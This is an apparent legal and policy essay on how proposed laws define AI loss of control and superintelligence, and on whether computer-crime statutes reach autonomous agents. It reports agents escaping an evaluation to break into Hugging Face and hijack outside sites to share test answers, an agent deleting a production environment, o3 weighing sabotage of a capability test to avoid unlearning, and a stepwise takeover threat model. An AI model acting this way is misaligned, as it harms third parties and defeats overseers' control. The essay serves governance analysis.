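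*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from December 2025. An Amazon Web Services agent assigned to fix a routine bug chose to delete and rebuild the production environment as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. According to the paper, the system was working as designed. S. 2938 would probably still cover the incident, because the agent exceeded the scope its operators intended.

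Neither deletion meets the Safety Report's definition, because the operators could switch the agent off. Even if a company had no backup and never recovered its data, the loss of control would not be permanent. A measure based on cost can't distinguish permanent damage from permanent loss of control.

Hidden abilities are difficult for a different reason. According to the Safety Report, some models have scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one evaluation, researchers asked OpenAI's o3 model questions about dangerous capabilities and warned it that a high score might lead to "unlearning", training that removes a capability. In its written reasoning, the model considered sabotaging its performance so that it would be deployed.

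The Kill Switch Act lists concealment of a capability as a covered incident but excludes anything that happens during testing, which is when developers look for dangerous abilities. SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, handles this better because it would exempt the o3 evaluation, which researchers designed to elicit deception, but not an ordinary test of biological knowledge. A model that hid a dangerous ability in the ordinary test could therefore trigger a report. The EU code might also apply, because a model that hides knowledge to avoid unlearning is harder for its developer to "modify".

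*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as any situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. This definition fits the case more easily, because a developer that has badly underestimated its model cannot predict what it will do. But new models often surprise their developers in small ways, so a law would have to limit this test to dangerous abilities.

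If a thief steals a model and it does exactly what he wants, a human still controls it, so neither the EU code nor the Safety Report, which refers to "anyone's control", covers the case. S. 2938 would cover it if the thief used the model for something its designers had prohibited. The Kill Switch Act might cover it too, but a shutdown order to the developer couldn't stop a copy on the thief's own computers. A definition of loss of control can safely leave this case out if another rule requires companies to report stolen weights promptly, but California's rule comes too late because it applies only after someone has been injured.

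Suppose, as a last case, that a country's tax office, courts and banks let obedient AI systems make more decisions every year, until hardly anyone can do the work without them. This would not count as loss of control under the American texts, but it might under the EU code, as with the single bank that came to depend on obedient agents.

The Safety Report's chapter on loss of control sets such "passive" cases aside, although its definition could include them. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition and counts this kind of gradual disempowerment as "accidental" loss of control. It would also count as loss of control for Chin and colleagues if the country could no longer change its goals. People already rely on pilots and engineers, so handing over work counts only if they could not take it back.

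It may be hard to tell when they no longer could. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 practitioners, report that operators check agents less carefully as the agents prove useful, and gradually give them authority they never meant to give. A law based on incidents works poorly here because no event starts the reporting deadline. Governments could learn more from regular drills in which staff run an essential service without AI.

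### The testing exclusion

Whether the Kill Switch Act would have covered the Hugging Face break-in depends mainly on the bill's exclusion for testing. The U.S. House of Representatives bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and it repeats this condition in its definition of a loss-of-control scenario.

OpenAI could reasonably argue that the break-in was exempt. It began in a planned evaluation with set tasks and an automated scorer, and the agents were still trying to beat that evaluation when they attacked. Red-teaming under the bill requires a controlled environment, realistic conditions and an adversarial method, so "other structured testing" must lack at least one of these, possibly the controlled environment. OpenAI could add that courts are often reluctant to impose penalties when a law's wording is unclear, and that companies may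 test less if they have to report what they find.

Alternatively, the exemption may have ended when the agents got out. An environment is not controlled if hundreds of agents can use it to attack another company. The attack also did not simulate real-world conditions, because Hugging Face's servers were real. Courts tend to read a general phrase such as "other structured testing" as covering only things similar to the specific example before it, which here is red-teaming. Red-teaming deserves an exemption largely because developers contain it, and a test without containment is not very similar. Even if the evaluation as a whole was structured testing, nobody had planned an attack on Hugging Face as part of it.

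This narrower reading of the exemption seems better, mainly because the broad reading has absurd results. The exemption applies to all four kinds of covered incident, including conduct that kills at least ten people. If everything that began in a test stayed exempt, an agent could escape from an evaluation and switch off a hospital's ventilators without causing a covered incident, however many patients died. Developers may also lower a model's safeguards for a test, as OpenAI did, so the broad reading would protect companies when their models were most dangerous.

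The bill's history doesn't settle the question. The draft on Lieu's website is stamped July 13, 2026, one day after the attack's peak and eight days before OpenAI disclosed it, so the drafters could hardly have had the break-in in mind when they wrote the exclusion. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on July 23, apparently with the same wording, and Lieu's office presented it as following the incident. This suggests the sponsors thought it would cover similar events. But courts give press releases little weight, and OpenAI could argue that sponsors who wanted to cover the break-in had two days to change the text.

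Even under the narrower view, someone has to decide when the test ended. If the exemption ended when one OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet in late May, and the team's knowledge counted as the company's, the 15-day reporting period would have run out by mid-June, about a month before the attack. If the exemption ended only with the attack, and OpenAI learned of the attack on July 20, the company would have had until August 4 to report.

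The controlled-environment requirement also affects the other incidents. Anthropic believed its evaluations were isolated, but they had an open internet connection from the start, so they may never have qualified as red-teaming. AISI had left the connection open on purpose. If the exemption depended on actual control, testers would have a good reason to check their barriers, but they could lose the exemption through an honest mistake.

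SB 53's narrower exclusion, which *The Frontier Act* (2026) shares, avoids most of these problems. Congress could also end the Kill Switch Act's exemption once a system acts on any computer, account or person that the testers had not cleared. This would cover the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI without involving Homeland Security in every failed laboratory test. Hidden abilities would need a separate rule, because a model can conceal them without acting outside the test.

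### Different duties for different degrees

Two questions sort the cases better than the system's goals or the amount of damage: whether the system went beyond what the responsible people had authorized, and whether those people could notice and stop it in time. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, combines both in its *Q&A* (2026), which defines loss of control as models "diverging from authorized constraints" to the point where a human operator can no longer prevent or limit undesired outcomes.

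Investigators could answer both questions largely from written instructions, access permissions and server logs, without determining the software's goals. The law would also have to specify whose control counts. Otherwise, a thief could count as one of the "responsible people", and a model that followed its developer's instructions in violation of a court order would raise no concern.

A single definition would still be too broad for some duties or too narrow for others. A law could therefore set three degrees:

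| Degree | What has happened | Duty or power | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | A system exceeds its authorized limits, but its operator quickly stops it | The company records the event | A coding agent deletes a database |
| Evasion | A system gets around a safeguard, acts on outsiders without permission or hides a dangerous ability | The company reports within days, even if nobody is hurt or the event began in a test | The Hugging Face break-in |
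| Continuing loss | The responsible people cannot stop the system, or cannot prevent a serious recurrence | Officials may order proportionate action | A model keeps copying itself to new servers |

METR has proposed something similar for the first two degrees. It wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review those investigations.

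Apollo's degrees would need changes to work for this purpose. Judged by cost, the Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly be a Deviation, which Stix and colleagues don't count as loss of control. But they call some deviations "canaries in the coal mine", meaning early signs of worse events, and a reporting law should cover those. Their $1.4 billion threshold might help officials decide how much disruption an emergency order could justify, but it shouldn't determine whether a company has to report.

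Gruetzemacher proposes basing the response on the cause of the loss of control as well as its severity. For accidental loss, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall sharply. For a system that intentionally undermines human control, he recommends measures that officials authorize and escalate, because the system may adapt to each response. This makes sense in theory, but officials would have to judge the system's intention during an emergency. The Hugging Face agents evaded barriers, which looks adversarial, but he lists unplanned coordination among agents as an example of accidental loss. He accepts that the two categories can overlap. In a mixed case, officials could begin with measures that work for both, such as isolating the affected computers.

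Companies would have a reason to put their own incidents in the lowest degree, and an incident could move from one degree to another within hours. The law could require companies to choose the higher degree when in doubt and allow a regulator to inspect their records. Good records would also help the companies. If OpenAI's team had logged what it saw in May where the company's security leaders could find it, those leaders might have understood the related incident on July 5 before the attack on Hugging Face reached its peak.

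## Defining superintelligence by its power over the state

A ban on superintelligence has to describe a system before anyone builds it, whereas definitions of loss of control describe an event that investigators can compare with a record of what happened. Some drafters define superintelligence by comparing its abilities with people's, and others by whether it could overpower the authorities.

The law needs its own definition of "superintelligence" because politicians use the word loosely. In September 2026, President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If a statute banning superintelligence used the word that way, it would ban AI in general.

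### Abilities compared with people's

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, counts a system as superintelligent only if it meets three criteria or could easily be modified to meet them: it works autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, matches or exceeds people in most cognitive domains or tasks, and has the potential to change itself in ways that could escape human control. The bill wouldn't ban such a system. According to LegisTrack, a site that summarizes legislation, Congress's options would include national-level intervention if AI approaches superintelligence.

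On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as any system that meets either of two tests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary of their plan, describes the first test as covering AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". This is close to one of the three features in S. 2938, but here that feature alone is enough. A system that worked only when a person prompted it and could not change itself might therefore be illegal.

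The sponsors seem to have tightened this test before they introduced the bill. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also reports that the system must exceed human ability. If these reports are right, a system that only matches people would no longer meet the test, and the test would refer to "most" tasks instead of "a broad range".

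Neither wording specifies which people the system has to beat. Suppose testers give a model 100 cognitive tasks. It does at least as well as a typical adult on 90 and better on 80. Compared with a specialist in each task, it does at least as well on 60 and better on 40.

| Compared with | Matches or exceeds | Exceeds | Superintelligent under the earlier wording? | Superintelligent under the later wording? |
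|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | 90 tasks | 80 tasks | Yes | Yes |
| A specialist in each task | 60 tasks | 40 tasks | Probably | No |

Today's leading models write code, prove theorems, translate text and draft legal documents better than most adults, so they may well qualify under both wordings if the standard is a typical adult. The choice of tasks matters too, since a list of written exams would favor the models much more than a list that included running a business for five years.

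The rest of the bill suggests that the sponsors intended a higher standard. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, but only until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies could then apply for a charter to build them. If the first test already covered today's leading models, the permanent ban would prohibit many of the systems that the department was supposed to license. A court would probably avoid that result, especially because American courts tend to resolve serious doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. But few developers would want to rely on a court to do so, because individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

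Current models may be more likely to be banned under another part of the bill. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Models have already deceived people in tests. Stan, however, says the bill's official summary lists self-modification as a warning sign, which sounds more like a reason to investigate a system than to ban it. If Casar's description is accurate, the ban on precursors would cover existing models well before the ban on superintelligence did.

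### Power compared with the authorities'

The American bill's second test covers a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary said this could include "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". "Undermining" is much weaker than "overthrowing", since a successful disinformation campaign could undermine a government without disempowering humanity. A court would probably still require disempowerment, because the summary mentions the government only as an example of it.

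The British bill relies entirely on a test of power. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on September 8, 2026. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft, titled *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage British security because of its power to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities: the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The list leaves out Parliament and the courts.

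The definition hardly changed between the draft and the bill's introduction. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes it with "capability" where the draft has "capabilities". That makes no legal difference, because the Interpretation Act 1978 normally treats the singular as including the plural. Other clauses may change more, because Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP introduce a bill with little more than a title and publish the full text later.

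A test of power has the advantage of measuring the danger directly. A brilliant mathematical system that couldn't threaten anyone would be legal, and nobody would have to decide whether "human performance" means an average person's or an expert's. But the definition doesn't mention intelligence, so it could cover narrow systems. An agent that could shut down water companies and hospitals while evading the police might qualify even if it was useless at everything else.

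ControlAI could reply that the damage must occur "because of" the system's power over the authorities, whereas a hospital attack usually succeeds because the hospital has poor security. This reading is fair but may exclude few attacks. If the police could normally stop a hospital attack within an hour, the attack would cause serious damage only because the system could evade them.

Sobel's earlier proposal, new clause 12, would let a minister shut down data centers in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* makes the stronger claim that this clause defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". However, the phrase appears only in a duty to report on "superintelligent AI", and the shutdown power doesn't depend on it. If Parliament passed the clause, the law would describe superintelligence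 but would hardly define it for general use.

### Precursors, intention and recklessness

Power over the state is hard to measure, so most of ControlAI's draft deals with three kinds of precursor. The home secretary would have to specify certain precursors in regulations and could add others.

| Precursor | What the regulations must include | What the draft does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing capacity for AI | Designated suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what purpose |
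| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology | Developers take precautions to avoid material improvements |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Anyone who intentionally pursues it commits a crime |

A skill counts only if the system can use it independently, that is, without meaningful human direction over the important steps. The use is still independent if a person only supplies a password or carries out the system's instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably have met this standard for hacking.

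The draft makes it a crime to intentionally work on developing superintelligence or facilitating its development. Facilitating includes any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill, and good intentions are no defense. A British security company might train an agent to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that the clients can fix the weaknesses it finds. The same training would help the agent break in without permission. A prosecutor could argue that the company had intentionally facilitated superintelligence, even though it only wanted to sell security checks.

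The draft also covers people who act with "reckless disregard". A prosecutor would have to show that there was a substantial risk that the defendant's work could develop or facilitate superintelligence, and that the defendant ignored the risk or went ahead despite it when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. This test is stricter on defendants than the usual English approach. In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords held that recklessness in criminal damage requires the defendant to be aware of the risk. Under the draft, a developer who never thought about the risk could be guilty if a reasonable developer would have.

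The court presumes a substantial risk if the work materially improved a precursor skill or had a material connection with one, which further eases the prosecutor's task. "Material" means that an expert would see a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. Models that get better at writing software usually get better at finding weaknesses in it, so the presumption could apply to almost every new frontier model. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer behaved unreasonably, but a failure to take the required precautions would normally be enough.

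It is unclear whether a developer could rebut the presumption of substantial risk. The rule on precautions applies "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", but the presumption has no such wording, which may imply that no evidence can rebut it. A British court would probably try to avoid that reading. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a drugs case, the House of Lords said that a court could protect the presumption of innocence by reading a similar burden as requiring the defendant only to raise evidence, so that the prosecution must still prove its case. ControlAI could remove the doubt by adding the wording from the precautions rule to the presumption.

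The maximum sentence for an individual is life imprisonment. A company could pay up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each further day of the offense. For a company with a turnover of £100 billion, that would be £10 billion plus about £13.7 million a day. The court would also have to confiscate the relevant models, code and hardware, and normally order their destruction.

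Life imprisonment is also the maximum sentence for gross negligence manslaughter, another English offense that punishes a form of carelessness. But manslaughter requires a death, and a developer could commit ControlAI's offense without harming anyone. ControlAI softens the effect by requiring the home secretary to set up a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution doesn't stop developers from reporting accidents. The draft also contains errors, including a fine for ignoring the required precautions that refers to the wrong subsection, one about reviewing an assessment.

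### Automated AI research

The accelerant offense probably has the most immediate effect. It covers AI systems that carry out AI research "to a substantial extent" and with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

The leading laboratories already use agents to write code and run experiments, and some of this work would probably be criminal in Britain. An agent has no material autonomy if it runs 50 experiments that a researcher designed, but it probably does if it designs the experiments, trains the models overnight and shows the researcher the results in the morning. The offense has no minimum size, so it could also apply to a student whose software searches for a better way to recognize birds, as long as the software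 counts as an AI system. Safety research, such as an agent inventing new tests for deception in other models, is also AI research and isn't exempt.

Companies could continue much of this work if a person approved each stage in advance. The draft doesn't specify how careful the approval must be. Under the rule on precursor skills, a person's involvement doesn't count if it is "nominal or perfunctory", but the rule on automated research has no similar phrase. A laboratory might therefore comply even if its manager approved 200 experiments a day without reading them. If the drafters wanted real supervision, they should have used the same phrase in both rules.

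The offense applies only when a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. It would not cover most American laboratories, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Organizational steps count as part of the work, so its London staff could be liable for research run on computers in another country.

### Whether anyone could prove it in advance

Nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat a state. Testers can measure parts of the task, such as breaking into a network or persuading volunteers, but they have to estimate how the parts would work together. Suppose a takeover requires a system to get money, obtain computing power, enter military networks, recruit helpers and survive attempts to shut it down. If the steps are independent and each has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all five is about 33 percent. At 95 percent per step,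 it is about 77 percent. Small errors in measuring each step could therefore change whether a system is judged more likely to succeed than to fail. ControlAI's definition covers a system that "can" cause serious damage, but doesn't specify how likely success has to be.

Whether a system meets this definition also depends on the state's defenses. A system might be able to defeat the British police in 2027 but not in 2030, after they had acquired better defenses. The same model could then be superintelligent when its developer started work but not when a jury heard the case. Definitions based on ability have the advantage of comparing systems with human cognitive performance, which changes much more slowly.

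The British draft partly avoids the problem, because the crime of intentional development doesn't require a finished system. A prosecutor could use a company's plans and staff messages to show what it was trying to build. But a company that promises investors "superintelligence" usually means a system that is better than people at intellectual work, so its directors could sincerely say that they never wanted anything capable of defeating the army.

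The dispute would then be about whether a system with very high ability also gains power over the state. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, assumed that it does when he told the House of Lords on January 29, 2026, that people will have lost control of a system once it surpasses them in all domains. Hansard, Parliament's official record, reports his speech in *Superintelligent AI* (2026). If he is right, definitions based on ability and on power describe much the same systems, and evidence of either ability or power is evidence of the other. But power also depends on access to money, machines and people, and on whether the authorities have capable AI of their own. The link between ability and power is therefore plausible but very hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt.

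Prosecutors would therefore rely mostly on the provisions on precursors. Experts can measure whether a model has become better at hacking, and a prosecutor can show that a laboratory automated its research. The home secretary could also publish tests and thresholds, which courts would treat as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of a material improvement. The drawback is that the law would mostly punish things that fall far short of superintelligence.

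### A system that obeys its owner in a coup

If a minister used a fully obedient AI system to disable the army's communications and take over the government, the state would lose control of the country even though the minister still controlled the system.

This system would be superintelligent under ControlAI's definition, which doesn't require it to act alone or disobey anyone. It would probably not qualify under S. 2938, which requires a potential to escape human control, unless someone could easily modify the system to have that potential. The system might meet the Sanders–Casar bill's first test through its general ability, but the second test is harder to apply because it refers to the disempowerment of humanity, and the minister who would take power is human. The sponsors' summary mentions the overthrow of the government, which suggests that one person's seizure of power could be enough.

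Sobel's argument for his bill is narrower than the bill's definition of superintelligence. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he describes superintelligence as "a threat actor in its own right" and says it would not be a weapon that a country could possess and wield. But an obedient system used in a coup would be such a weapon. The bill's broader definition seems better for a security law, because the armed forces and police need protection from an owner who uses a system to seize power as well as from a system that disobeys its owner.

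The draft would also bind the Crown, so the government couldn't legally build such a system. But the home secretary would make the regulations and authorize the inspections, which would give little protection if the home secretary was part of the plot. Parliament could reduce this risk by giving some of these powers to an independent body.

### The arguments over a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that ordinary regulation would come too late. Clement-Jones told the Lords that no method exists for controlling AI that is smarter than people, so rules about its use would fail. Sobel adds that superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as much as any other, which would remove much of the reason to race for it. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents the bill as holding AI companies to promises they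 had already made, such as OpenAI's statement that it would halt development if its technology outgrew its ability to operate safely. Cappelletti quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who support the bill.

One objection to a ban is that other countries might keep developing superintelligence. President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If superintelligence turned out to be controllable, a country that had banned it could be at a serious disadvantage. Both bills address this by requiring the government to seek an international ban, and Clement-Jones pointed to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He said that every country had signed it within two years, but it didn't reach universal ratification until 2009. The chemicals also had workable substitutes. The protocol shows that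 a worldwide ban is possible, but it is weak evidence that a ban on superintelligence would be quick.

Britain's technology minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told the Lords on January 26, 2026 that people still debate what superintelligence means and whether it is achievable. According to Hansard, she also said that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI at the point of use, while the AI Security Institute watches for new risks. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support Sobel's bill, but the government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were still considering narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

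Disagreement over a definition is a weak reason not to legislate. Countries have never agreed on a general definition of terrorism, but Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 has one because the courts need it. Doubt about whether superintelligence is achievable isn't decisive either, since a ban on something impossible would be very little burden. But this argument applies only to the ban itself, because the limits on hacking skills and automated research would be burdensome from the start, even if nobody ever built a superintelligent system.

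The strongest legal objection to using this definition in criminal law is that people couldn't tell what was illegal. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which applies in Britain, requires criminal laws to be clear enough for people to foresee what is illegal. American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury, partly because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. Judges would have even less basis for deciding whether an AI system could overthrow a government.

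Supporters could answer that many criminal laws use imprecise words, such as "reasonable" and "dangerous", and that detailed regulations would specify what developers must do. That answers the objection for the required precautions, but a developer who took all of them could still be charged with intentional or reckless development. Roll Call quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who praised the American sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

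One such approach would keep life imprisonment for people who knowingly try to build a system that could overpower the state, whether or not they succeed. Everyone else would need a license once their model passed published tests for hacking, weapons development or automated research. Licensing wouldn't require anyone to predict whether a model could overpower the state, and a company that misjudged its model could lose its license without its engineers going to prison.

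## Whether cybersecurity law reaches an AI system that acts on its own

The bills on superintelligence would create new crimes, but hacking has been a crime in the United States and Britain for decades, including when someone deliberately uses an AI agent to do it. It is much harder to say who has committed a crime when nobody told the agent to break in. The laws on reporting cyber incidents don't depend on finding a criminal, but most of them require the victim to report, and the victim may not know about the incident.

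### The American hacking offenses

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. It also punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage as a result. Victims who lose at least $5,000 in a year can sue.

A federal appeals court said in August 2026 that an AI agent can't be the offender. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser with an assistant that shops for its users. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote that "whoever" in the law means a person, including a corporation, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". The assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and received instructions back, but those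 servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon, and it lifted an order against Perplexity.

The ruling may not help OpenAI much. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the question was new and that the court decided it on the facts presented. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) concludes that a person always does the accessing and that the difficulty is working out who. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI started the agents for its own purposes, not for a customer, so if the agents were tools, OpenAI was using them. Hugging Face clearly had not authorized the access, so the remaining question is whether OpenAI had the mental state the law requires.

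### Whether anyone at OpenAI intended the access

Nothing made public so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted to enter Hugging Face's servers. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) considers the case notable because it apparently involved neither a malicious human nor step-by-step human direction. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. OpenAI's staff apparently thought the agents were attacking practice targets. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute.

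Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, disagrees. He told a Senate hearing in September that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the break-in, they would read like an indictment containing a confession. The comparison conveys how bad the conduct was, but it also adds the intent that the case lacks. American courts can attribute an employee's intent to the employer, but the law doesn't recognize any intent in a program that they could attribute. Congress could change that, but a court would be reluctant to do so in a criminal case.

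Prosecutors could look to *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student who released a self-copying program in 1988. It spread much faster than he expected and disabled thousands of computers, though he had not intended the damage. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) cites the case as guidance because the program spread without further direction from its creator. It also cites a lawsuit against Porsche, in which a court allowed a CFAA claim over a remote software update that caused unintended damage. But unlike OpenAI's staff, who were surprised by the access itself, both defendants intended the access and were surprised only by the damage. Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to its customers' cars.

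The same difficulty affects the offense of reckless damage, which Cohen and colleagues consider a plausible basis for liability. They argue that a company could be reckless if it disables a capable model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit software weaknesses and leaves it a route to the internet. That may well be reckless in the ordinary sense, but the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that even the CFAA offenses aimed at carelessness require intentional access first. This seems the better reading of the statute. It is also unclear how much "damage" the agents did, since the CFAA defines the word as impairing data or systems and they mainly copied data. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 more clearly caused damage when it deleted a company's records, but that case raises the same problem with intention.

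Later incidents might be easier to prosecute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know what its agents could do. AISI's figures partly support this argument. Its agents took unsanctioned actions toward outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. If the runs were independent and the rate stayed the same, the chance of at least one such action in another 50 runs would be 1 − (112/122)⁵⁰, or about 99 percent, so a tester who repeated the experiment unchanged could expect an agent to misbehave.

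But someone can know that an accident is nearly inevitable without intending it. A construction company that builds enough skyscrapers can be almost certain that someone will be injured, but it isn't accused of assault. Congress also replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in parts of the CFAA in 1986, partly to protect people who access the wrong files by mistake. Kajunju's argument would be stronger against a company that saw an agent attacking a particular victim and let it continue.

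Consumers may be in the same position as developers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a man in Australia whose AI agent allegedly broke into a fitness class's booking software and removed another customer to get him a place. Under the reasoning in the Perplexity case, an American court might find that the user had accessed the system. But he had asked only for a place in the class, so he probably lacked the necessary intention, and so did the developer.

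Federal officials have shown little enthusiasm for prosecuting the laboratories. According to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company whose reckless testing of agents caused substantial damage. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to a company.

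*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that no prosecutor had brought criminal charges by mid-October. A June 2026 executive order directs the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order may affect which cases prosecutors choose, but it can't remove an element of a crime.

### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

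Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has much the same gap. A person commits the section 1 offense only if they intend to gain access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorized. The intention doesn't have to concern any particular computer, so a hacker who releases an agent to break into whatever it can find is guilty. But a researcher who expects an agent to stay in a test environment isn't guilty under section 1 if it gets out and breaks into other computers.

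Parliament added section 3ZA in 2015 to deal with the most serious attacks. It covers an unauthorized act that causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. The damage can be in any country, and the act doesn't have to be its main cause. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the harm caused or risked is loss of life, injury or serious damage to national security. The section also treats causing an act to be done as doing it, which fits cases where a person has an AI agent carry out the act.

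Suppose a British laboratory's agents escape from a test and shut down part of the electricity grid, and hospital patients die. The damage would easily be serious enough for section 3ZA, and the laboratory may have been reckless. But the section also requires the person to know, at the time of the act, that the act is unauthorized, and staff who thought the agents were attacking a simulated grid wouldn't have known that. A prosecutor might have to charge them with gross negligence manslaughter instead, which doesn't require that knowledge.

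| Offense | State of mind about the access or act | State of mind about damage |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, obtaining information | Intentional access | None required |
| CFAA, reckless damage | Intentional access | Recklessness |
| California's computer crime statute, unauthorized access | Knowingly gaining access or causing it | None required |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Intends access and knows it is unauthorized | None required |
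| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Knows the act is unauthorized | Intention or recklessness about impairing a computer |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3ZA | Knows the act is unauthorized | Intention or recklessness about serious damage |

The legal position could change once a laboratory's staff found out what its agents were doing. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smoldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger by accident and then recklessly done nothing about it. A British court could apply the same principle to a laboratory that discovers its agents on someone else's servers and leaves them running to finish the test.

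This makes the early warnings at OpenAI more important. One of its teams saw agents reaching the internet in late May. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes OpenAI agents hijacking a German wiki and RubyGems, a site that hosts code, that same month to share test answers. Someone at a British laboratory would be much closer to guilt if they recognized that its agents were using an outsider's website without permission and let them carry on. Knowing only that agents had broken OpenAI's own rules would not be enough.

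### California's suit against OpenAI

California has avoided the problem of intention by relying on civil law. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, and neither claim requires proof that anyone intended the break-in.

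The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but it removed safeguards and missed signs that agents had escaped. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can also rely on a violation of another statute, which could in principle include California's computer crime law. That statute is slightly broader than the CFAA because it covers anyone who knowingly causes unauthorized access as well as anyone who gains it, but knowledge would still be hard to prove.

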